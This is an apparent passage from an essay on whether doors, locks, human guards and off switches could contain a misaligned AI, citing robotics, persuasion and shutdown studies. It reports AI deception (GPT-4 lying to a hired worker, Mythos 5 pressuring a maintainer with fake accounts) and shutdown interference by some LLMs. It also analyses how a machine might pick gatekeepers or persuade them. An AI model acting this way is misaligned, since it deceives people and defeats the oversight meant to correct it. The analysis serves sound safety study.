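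In Pomona in 2015, robots struggled with doors even with help from trained operators. A robot running the DoorMan program did about as well alone as with an expert at the controls, succeeding 83% of the time against 80%. That gap may be chance, since Calvert and colleagues point out that Xue's team does not report the number of attempts. Calvert's team also notes that the program ran its vision on a separate computer. Cutting the connection to that computer would have been a more reliable way to stop the robot than closing the door.

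Alex, which carries its own computers, walked up to a door and opened it in all 23 runs, 11 by pushing and 12 by pulling. All the runs used the same laboratory door on the same night, and the robot never went through it. The team left out that step because the robot's walking was too unreliable and a fall might have damaged it.

When the team moved Alex's pull-door routine to the break-room door, whose handle had a stronger spring, the robot kept falling in the doorway. An expert got the routine working after almost two hours of adjustments, partly because this door had no closer, which allowed a safer pattern of steps.

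Alex coped much better with interference than the robots in DARPA's contest, where a breeze was enough to defeat one of them. In one run, a person pulled the door out of Alex's hand four times, and then someone stood in the doorway. The robot tried again each time, waited for the doorway to clear and got through in 65 seconds.

### Wheels, errands and lifts

A robot on wheels has less trouble keeping its balance. In *Video2DoorTraversal*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a four-legged robot with one arm and wheels for feet. They filmed a door with a phone, turned the video into a simulated copy, and trained the robot on it. On five push doors prepared this way, the real robot succeeded 97% of the time and took about 13 seconds. On similar push doors it had not trained on, it succeeded 81% of the time.

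In short trials, robots can also get through doorways around people. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) reports that a physical robot succeeded in all 15 undisturbed runs and in 14 of 15 with a person in the way.

In *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings*, Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested a one-armed, wheeled robot in a three-storey elderly-care facility and a university office building while people were living and working there. The robot carried objects and messages, completing 88.6% of 79 tasks in the care facility and 80.0% of 40 in the office building.

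| Site | Failed doors | Failed lift rides | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care facility | 6 of 115 | 3 of 44 | 9 of 79 |
| Office building | 5 of 42 | 3 of 25 | 8 of 40 |

At both sites, the number of failed attempts at doors and lifts equals the number of failed tasks. Doors and lifts therefore seem to explain nearly all the failures, although they stopped the robot only occasionally. Many of the problems began when the robot misjudged its position, especially in the office building's long, featureless corridors. In other cases, the arm met more resistance than its safety limit allowed and had to start again.

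The robot also had a lot of help. The researchers had mapped both buildings beforehand, including each door's width and which way it opened, and a supervisor accompanied the robot to rescue it when necessary. It took about two minutes per door on average, which would have given a person time to get away.

The robot could not get through one common type of door, the pull door with an automatic closer. To pull a door fully open, it had to let go of the handle partway through and take hold again on the other side. When it let go, the closer would swing the door shut, and the robot had no second arm to hold it. A second arm does help. *Diffusion Policy for Coordinated Control of a Nonholonomic Mobile Base* (2026) describes a two-armed robot on wheels that reliably opened and passed through damped pull doors.

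This robot couldn't climb stairs either, but it could take the lift. It pressed the button, waited for the people inside to get out, and drove in within the six seconds it had before the doors closed. Stairs therefore don't stop a robot that can press a button if the building has a lift.

### One door and ten doors

A robot's success rate on a single door overstates how far it could travel through a building. If the outcome at each door is independent, Schulze's robot, which had a 94.8% success rate in the care facility, would get through ten doors in a row 59% of the time. DoorMan, at 83%, would do so 16% of the time.

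This is reassuring about a robot that has to cross a whole building, but much less so about a single door. A company can't sell a delivery robot with an 83% success rate, because customers need it to work nearly every time. But a door that stops the robot only one time in six is a very poor barrier for someone hiding behind it, who needs the robot to fail every time.

A door only delays a robot that loses its grip, because the robot can try again, as Alex did. But a humanoid that falls in the doorway and breaks may not get another attempt.

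### Stairs

Robots have improved faster on stairs, which need no hands, than with doors. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a humanoid that uses a depth camera to sense the ground. Some of the researchers work for Noetix, the robot's manufacturer. The robot succeeded in 98 of 100 trials across stairs, a 40-centimetre platform, a 70-centimetre gap and stepping stones. On indoor stairs with 20-centimetre steps, it succeeded in all 20 trials. The trials also included walking backwards on stairs outside its camera's view.

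*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports that its robot succeeded in all ten attempts to climb stairs and all ten attempts to descend them. Without the part of the method that deals with the edges of steps, the robot succeeded in only eight of ten climbs and six of ten descents, and one photograph shows it slipping off an edge. In *FastStair* (2026), a full-sized humanoid climbed 33 steps at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou within 12 seconds, taking them two at a time, a pace most people could not match.

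These are small numbers of trials. A robot that fell on one flight in ten would have a 12% chance of completing 20 flights without a fall. A robot that fell once in a hundred flights would fall about every ten days if it used the stairs ten times a day. That would be unacceptable in a family home, but people could not rely on the stairs to stop the robot from reaching them.

The best-known stair videos of the autumn come from AGIBOT, a Chinese manufacturer. Xinhua's *Chinese-made humanoid robot moves up and down stairs with ease* (2026) shows AGIBOT's A3 on stairs in early November. Twelve days later, Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) showed the A3 Ultra, which also squeezes sideways through narrow gaps and, according to the caption, finds its own way. The measured trials make the videos believable, but neither video gives the number of attempts or failures,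 so they can't show how reliable the robots are.

### Fifty minutes and 26 seconds

On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human world record is about 57 minutes. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes (Fortune, *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has*, 2026), and only six of the 21 entrants finished (Smithsonian magazine, *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*, 2026).

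Lightning was among the about 40% of robots that steered themselves, while people controlled the others remotely. Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but it was remotely controlled, and the rules multiplied its time by 1.2, to almost 58 minutes.

The organisers and teams did much to make this possible. Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) says that the robots started 30 seconds apart, each accompanied by a judge in a golf cart who recorded battery swaps and penalties. A full night-time rehearsal a week earlier included navigating the route, according to Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). The positioning company Qianxun says in *From Remote Control to Full Autonomy* (2026) that it supplied more than two-thirds of the self-steering teams with equipment accurate to within centimetres. Lightning may not have used this equipment,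 but most of its rivals could follow a known track instead of finding their way along an unfamiliar road.

Scientific American (2026) reports that Lightning crashed into a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to set it upright. Smithsonian magazine also says this happened to the winner late in the race, but other accounts say the runner-up crashed.

The course included slopes, curves and narrow sections but no doors to open, so the race provides little evidence about whether doors stop robots. It does weaken the reassurance that people can simply walk away from one. Lightning averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, and almost nobody could outrun it for long, so going indoors would be a better option than running.

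### Hands, touch and household errands

Rodney Brooks, the Roomba pioneer who recommended closed doors in 2015, remains doubtful about humanoids. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies were training robots on video and movement data while leaving out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, roughly a thousand in each fingertip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a person with numb fingertips took several times as long as usual to pick up and light a match. On this view, no amount of video will teach a robot to use its hands well, because video doesn't record the sense of touch that people rely on.

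The door trials partly support Brooks. Calvert and colleagues say that they wanted Alex to use force to sense when a handle has turned all the way, but have not had time to build this properly. They also chose balls for their sorting demonstrations because the robot is still bad at judging which way round an object is. Yet Alex opened its laboratory door every time without a good sense of touch. A lever is a large, simple object that moves in one direction, and architects favour it partly because people can work it with an elbow. Brooks's argument applies better to keys, bolts and child-proof catches than to lever handles. The repeated humanoid trials used levers and push bars, so they provide little evidence about round knobs.

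Even a robot with good hands needs software that can direct them well. In 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, published Butter-Bench, a test in which a language model directs a robot vacuum cleaner through errands such as finding a package of butter and delivering it to someone. People load and unload the robot, so it needs no dexterity. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people using the same controls averaged 95%.

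That score is more than a year old, and language models have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about what they could do now. It also matters less for doors than it may seem, because DoorMan and the stair-climbing robots used no language model to place their feet. A model that can only choose a destination could leave the walking to similar software.

Humanoids are no longer confined to a few laboratories. The research firm Omdia, cited by Fortune, estimates that AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025, and UBTech more than 1,000. These figures don't measure what the robots can do, and a robot that a university buys for research may never be used on stairs. According to The Express Tribune (2026), commercially worthwhile uses of humanoids were mostly still in trials in April, and Chinese companies were struggling to write software that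 would make the robots as efficient as human factory workers.

### The barriers that still hold

The narrow claim that current robots get stuck on ordinary obstacles is still true of most robots people own, since most are vacuum cleaners. The best humanoids can now get past such obstacles, at least when engineers have prepared them and are standing nearby. None of these trials shows that a robot without special preparation could handle unfamiliar doors and stairs for months with nobody there to pick it up.

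| Barrier | Ordinary robot vacuum | Schulze's one-armed wheeled robot | Best humanoids in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Stop most models | Stop it, unless there is a lift | Rarely stop them |
| Unlocked door without a closer | Stops it | Stopped it at 5% to 12% of doors | Stops them sometimes, often by making them fall |
| Pull door with a spring closer | Stops it | Stops it | Some can open one, but walking through is less reliable |
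| Locked door | Stops it | Stops it until a person helps | Untested in these trials |

A spring closer is a cheap improvement on a plain door, but it is already a weak defence against a robot with two arms. A lock is much better, and its main weakness is that somebody has the key. None of the studies tested whether a robot could pick a lock, find a key or break the door down, but a robot that can turn a lever has no obvious way past a good deadbolt.

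## Whether people would open the door for a machine

A machine that can't pick a lock can ask someone with the key to open it. Gray's answer to the cat carrier puzzle relied on this. If most people agree to such requests, a deadbolt provides much less protection than it seems to. Researchers have studied people's responses since at least 2010, at first with robots that asked openly and had good reasons to ask.

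### Robots without arms

Roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University built CoBot, a wheeled robot without arms, and programmed it to ask people for help with whatever it could not do itself. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes a version that guided visitors to their meetings. It asked people to open doors, to load cups of coffee onto it and, when it was lost, to show it where it was on a map. Five people who had never been in the building each followed it to four meetings. Four thought it asked for help too often, but only one said he would not use it again, though he might if it asked less.

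Asking too often also slowed the robot down. It finished a tour of twelve meetings fastest, in 1,653 seconds, when it asked only if two separate measures suggested it was lost. It asked 8 questions under that rule. Under a rule that led it to ask 62 questions, it took 2,015 seconds, longer than when it asked nobody.

A later robot, CoBot-2, also used the lifts. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in which it ran on four floors of an office building for two hours every weekday over two weeks. On a single ride it might ask someone to call the lift, say which one had arrived, hold the door, press the button for its floor and tell it when to get out. It completed 140 tasks, 66 of them on more than one floor, and waited a total of 62 minutes for help with the lifts, a little under a minute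 per multi-floor task. People who had never booked the robot helped it too.

These people had little reason to refuse, since emails and posters had announced the robot and most of them were about to press the lift button anyway. The trial shows that a robot without arms can get around a busy building if nobody objects to its presence, but a security door is there to keep unwanted visitors out.

### The dormitory door

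Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested whether people would let a robot through a door meant to keep strangers out. On evenings in March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot at the swipe-card entrances to two Harvard dormitories. Signs told residents not to let anyone follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. A hidden operator drove the robot and made it ask passers-by to let it in. The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people and explained the experiment to them only afterwards.

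| Robot | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain, asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Apparently delivering cookies, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone ignored the plain robot, but most let it in when it seemed to be making a delivery. Many of those who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for. People who were alone helped it leave more often than they helped it enter, but there were so few trials that the difference could be due to chance.

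In 15 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it anyway. The researchers suspect that people assumed somebody else would deal with the danger. Some mentioned a bomb only in the interview, when asked what had worried them, so they may not have been thinking about it at the door.

In the 30 trials in which the plain robot asked to enter, 13 people or groups let it in and only one ran to fetch a security guard. (The guard knew about the study and let the robot in.) Most of those who refused walked past, which left the robot free to ask the next person. If a real guard would have removed the robot for good, its chance of eventually getting in would be 13/14, or about 93%, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts, *s*/(*s* + *c*), where *s* is the chance of success at each attempt and *c* the chance of being caught.

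People may be just as careless with human strangers. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 test in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory study involved only students and one small, unthreatening robot, when such robots were a novelty. One student let it in to get a video for Snapchat. People who saw delivery robots every day might ignore them or hold the door without thinking.

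### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would still trust a robot after it had made mistakes. Twenty-six people first followed a robot in an ordinary task, and it guided half of them badly. When the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke minutes later, all 26 followed the robot. According to Booth and colleagues, several participants who knew of a more direct way out said afterwards that they had trusted the robot because its illuminated sign identified it as an emergency guide.

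The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several less alarming explanations that the researchers considered, including that participants knew they were in no real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. In further trials, only mistakes during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow the robot. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

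Following a guide in a fire is usually sensible, and it differs from letting a machine past a barrier. The study is more relevant to oversight, because it suggests that people in a hurry may follow a machine's directions even if they saw it fail a few minutes earlier.

People do refuse some requests. Booth and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and others in which a home robot asked for odd favours, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. Participants were less willing to do things they could not undo, and none did anything that breached digital privacy.

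### Programs that hire people

A program without a body can pay someone to go to a door for it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, in a test before its release, had lied about having poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep programs out. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani founded RentAHuman, a marketplace for programs to hire people, which has been open since February 2026. By December it advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that, while helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

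Semafor also reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, but that is probably the number of workers wanted. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing that was active on 20 February and found 303, with places for 12,049 workers. About a third of the listings had come through channels built for software. People can use those channels too, and AI agents can use the ordinary website, so nobody knows how many of the employers were AI systems. The workers don't know either, since the site labelled almost all the listings as coming from humans, including every one that had come through the software channels.

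Many people were willing to do the work. The median listing had 29 applications and paid $25 per person. But only 37 listings were marked as completed, and the site showed no worker for 35 of them. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to get work through the site for two days and earned nothing.

By the end of May the site was larger, but few employers were openly machines. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings for real tasks, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Almost half (48.5%) required something in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled.

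YeckehZaare mainly studied the evidence that employers demanded. Employers asked for photographs in 37% of listings and for proof of the worker's identity in 31%. Such evidence matters because a worker hired by a program might take the money and do nothing. Requiring a photograph makes that harder, although a dishonest worker could fake one, and the program would have to notice.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent gains the physical abilities of the people it hires, so it can in effect drive cars and move objects. This is right, but hired people also use their own judgement, and how much protection that provides depends on what they know. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that marketplaces check combinations of harmless-looking tasks, because a worker who sees only one of them may have nothing to object to. RentAHuman lacked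 even simple checks in February. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules for spotting abusive listings, such as those seeking help with fraud or impersonation, and the rules flagged 52 of the 303 with one false alarm.

Mehta and Deshkumar found clear evidence that people used the site for abuse, but only hints that agents did things their owners had not intended. None of these studies shows a misaligned system hiring someone to get it past a barrier.

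Employees who work with a program every day see more of what it does. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the program interviewed candidates by phone before hiring them, according to Fortune. But the people it hired argue with it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that the program ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. They later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that shows customers its strangest purchases.

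### How persuasive the machines are

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained persuaders. The best recent test of that prediction is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

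| Persuader | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

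In the final experiment, which measured behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give their own money to the charity Save the Children. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also found in two experiments that written appeals by AI raised at least as much as appeals by people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI did no better than the coached debaters when they limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. Such a limit is a barrier because it works without anyone judging what the messages say. The limit would have cut the AI's effect by roughly 30%, which still leaves it as persuasive as a champion debater. All the conversations were in writing, where AI is strongest and canvassers lose any advantage they have in person.

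In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception, which is different from changing someone's mind about a policy. People took a quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. A partner, either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. When the partner was pushing the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% of the time with a human. These figures include people who would have got the question wrong anyway, so the share who were misled must be smaller.

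Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. This suggests that a guard who deals with the same system for months might learn to distrust it. The evacuation study suggests the opposite, but its participants had only minutes and thought there was a fire.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier experiments. AI was more persuasive than people in some and less persuasive in others, and context explained much of the variation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. If the human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64% of the time. The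 same paper cites a political study of 76,977 people, which found that a model's later training and its instructions affected its persuasiveness far more than its size did, so a misaligned system would not need to be one of the largest models to be persuasive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction now looks doubtful for text conversations, but these experiments do not quite refute it, because it was about getting people to act against their own interests. Donating costs money, but most donors are glad they gave, and a wrong quiz answer does very little harm to the person who gives it.

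### Relying on a machine

A machine may not need to persuade people to open a door if they already depend on it. For example, a patient who gets meals from a robot has a good reason to hold the door for it.

Relying on a machine in this way is different from being manipulated by it. A machine manipulates someone when it gets their help by giving them a false belief, or by exploiting a fear or an affection so that they don't stop to think. A useful test is whether the person would still help if they knew everything relevant about the request. The people who pressed lift buttons for CoBot-2 presumably would, but the students who let in the cookie robot might not, because its delivery company did not exist.

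Relying on a robot can still lead people to remove a barrier, even if nobody deceives them. The one-armed robot that Schulze and colleagues tested in a care facility could not get through pull doors with automatic closers. If such a robot carried medicines every day, the staff would have a reason to prop those doors open. Other machines could then get through too, including one that the staff would never have agreed to let through. A carer would also have reasons not to report a robot's odd behaviour if this meant losing it for a week, just as some people are reluctant to switch a robot off.

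### The AI box games

In 2002, long before there was a machine to test, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, used a game to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. Yudkowsky played an AI sealed in a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could win by refusing until the time was up, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours. The first two volunteers had been confident that no AI could persuade them, but both let it out. Yudkowsky later reported playing three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

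The players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky did not want people to read the arguments and decide that they would have resisted. As a result, nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. An argument may have convinced them as it would a real guard, or they may have reasoned about the game, for example that losing it would draw attention to a danger they took seriously. Nothing dangerous got out when they lost. There were also only five games, played with volunteers, and both players were human.

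The games show that it is possible to persuade a gatekeeper by text, at least when the gatekeeper is only playing. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 have control groups and published methods, so they are far better evidence for anything more precise.

### Trained guards and second keys

Most of these studies involved requests that were harmless or looked harmless. Nobody has published an experiment in which an AI system tried to persuade trained guards to release something they knew to be dangerous, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. Guards have reasons to be careful that a student at a dormitory door does not, because they have instructions, colleagues and a job to lose.

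But training does not always work. The airport employees in 1999 presumably knew the rules about restricted areas, and undercover agents still got past them 95% of the time. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured with fake accounts in 2026, however, rejected its code. People guarding something do better when they know a request is unusual, so a capable planner would have reason to choose requests that seem routine.

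A machine can also choose whom to ask. If 20 people have a key and each has a 5% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would agree is 64%. Training the most senior guard does little to lower that chance. Reducing the number of keys lowers it more, as does requiring at least two people to open the door.

The United States applies a *two-person rule* to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise if the other does something unauthorised. Suppose a guard has a 20% chance of agreeing to a machine's request, and a guard who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting it. With one guard, each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding and an 8% chance of being reported. If the machine can keep trying until somebody reports it, it eventually gets through 71% of the time. With two guards who decide separately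 and must both agree, each attempt has only a 4% chance of succeeding and a 15% chance of being reported by at least one of them, so the machine's overall chance falls to about 21%.

A two-person rule works only if the guards decide separately. In the dormitory study, groups were far more likely than people on their own to let the plain robot in. This is partly because any member of a group could open the door, while a two-person rule requires both guards to agree, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. If each member had decided independently, with the 3-in-16 chance of someone alone, even a group of five would have let the robot in only about 65% of the time. The actual figure was 71%, and most groups were pairs. The sample is small, but it suggests that people standing together reassure each other, so two guards in the same room may be little better than one.

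Two guards can also fail together if they rely on the same false information, which was Munroe's worry about the officers who turn the keys to nuclear missiles. It would help if each guard confirmed the request with a different person, through a channel the machine could not use. That takes time and staff, so it is practical for a missile or a laboratory's most dangerous system, but not for every door in a hospital.

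## Whether people can always switch the machine off

If a guard lets the machine out, people can still try to turn it off. Donald Trump said that people would "always have something to stop them", which he described as "a little gear", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 BBC radio lecture in which Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, Turing added, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". His remark assumes that people could get to the power. Omohundro and Russell later argued that a capable machine might try to stop people from switching it off, because a machine told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off. Others replied that a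 machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell, worked out what kind of machine would leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the result would be good for the person it works for. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

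Suppose the robot thinks that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

So the robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good. The extra 4 points come from the harm the person prevents.

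The robot has a reason to leave the switch working because its score is the benefit to the person, whereas Russell's coffee robot scored only for coffee. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot learns that the action was probably a bad idea. It would learn nothing from a switch that went off at random. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

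People are somewhere between a perfect judge and lightning. Suppose the person errs a fraction *e* of the time in both directions, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This falls to 4 when *e* is one third. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by acting alone.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. With the same gain and loss, a more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes.

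| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is right gains nothing by waiting for a person's approval, even if that person's judgment is perfect. If the person might make a mistake, the robot does worse by waiting. An overconfident robot would therefore be hard to stop even if it aimed to help.

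A machine would sometimes be right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. But in their game, the robot estimates how often the person errs. A system that understood its work much better than its operators did might judge them as unreliable as the toddler, and it might even be right. A machine's reason to leave the switch working therefore weakens as the gap in ability grows, which is when people would most want the switch to work.

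Making the robot doubt everything wouldn't solve this, because it would then ask about every action or do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. CoBot had a mild form of this problem, since it finished its tour later when it asked 62 questions than when it asked none.

Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate what the person wants from what the person communicates. If the person is fallible, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about what the person wants, and it may disable the switch even then.

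The original game is limited to one decision and one person, and disabling the switch carries no penalty for the robot. The person is the robot's only source of information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

The game's largest omission is misalignment, since its robot already aims to benefit the person and is unsure only about how. The result is useful advice for designers, but it gives no assurance about a machine that has ended up with some other aim. It is also hard to apply to a language model, which has no explicit list of probabilities about what people want that an engineer could check or adjust.

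Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that several of the thirteen language models they tested sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than self-preservation does, and a small replication on BlueDot's blog supports this explanation for one model. Either way, an off switch should not depend on how a model interprets its instructions.

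### A robot that asks to stay on

A machine that can't touch its switch may still talk to the person about to press it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, tested this in Germany with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot.

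A voice on a loudspeaker then told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said that it was afraid of the dark.

| Robot's behaviour | Left it on | Tried to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Objected | 13 of 43 | 30 of 43 |
| Stayed silent | 1 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

When asked why, eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Others said they had been given a free choice, or that they were curious about what it would do next.

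The people who did switch off an objecting robot hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with just under 5 when it stayed silent. They took about 14 seconds if the robot had been businesslike until it objected, but only 6 if it had been chatty and joking. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the friendly robot to be harder to switch off. They suspect that the businesslike robot's sudden show of emotion confused people.

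The 30% who left the robot on are a poor guide to how people would act in an emergency, because nobody had given them a reason to switch it off and leaving it running did no harm. People seem much less reluctant when someone in charge tells them what to do. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, although most giggled or laughed while doing it. But the students had known Nao for only ten minutes, and someone who had lived with a robot for years might find its pleas harder to ignore.

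People also had trouble using the off button, a less noticed result that may matter more in an emergency. Although the experimenter had shown everyone the button and explained that they had to hold it down, 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off needed more than one attempt, and 11 people needed help. They were calm, and the robot sat in front of them and did nothing to stop them except talk.

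### What machines need from people

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They could not rule extinction out, but concluded that it would be immensely difficult for a machine to bring about.

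The team thought a machine could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to acquire that aim, gain control of the physical systems that could achieve it, and persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep running without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had started to collapse.

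People have leverage because data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and no robot yet tested could do all the repairs unsupervised. The chips are even harder to replace. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, only a few manufacturers make chips suitable for advanced AI, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells some of the key technology for making them.

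These kinds of leverage work at very different speeds. Cutting the power is the quickest, though many data centres have generators and enough fuel to run for a day or more. Refusing to repair the machines might take weeks or months to have much effect. Ending chip production would not affect the chips already installed, which can run for years. Control over chip factories can therefore limit future systems, but it is a poor way to stop one that is already doing harm.

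A machine that depends on people can keep running without their informed consent. A power company supplies any customer who pays, and a technician replaces whichever part has failed. Neither would normally know what the computers were doing. Their work gives people leverage over the machine only if somebody tells them to stop and they agree.

A machine can do serious harm even if it needs people to survive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still running in OpenAI's own test environment. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the RAND report as finding that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. A hostile machine that still needed its maintainers would have a reason to keep them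 alive, but also to keep them from suspecting it.

### What people need from machines

People depend on machines too. *Un-unpluggability*, an online forum post, grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, where officials asked whether they could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. It lists six properties that make a system hard to stop:

- it becomes powerful too quickly for people to react
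- people don't notice its power or its harmful aims
- it has spare parts or copies
- other things that people value depend on it
- it can defend itself
- it spreads

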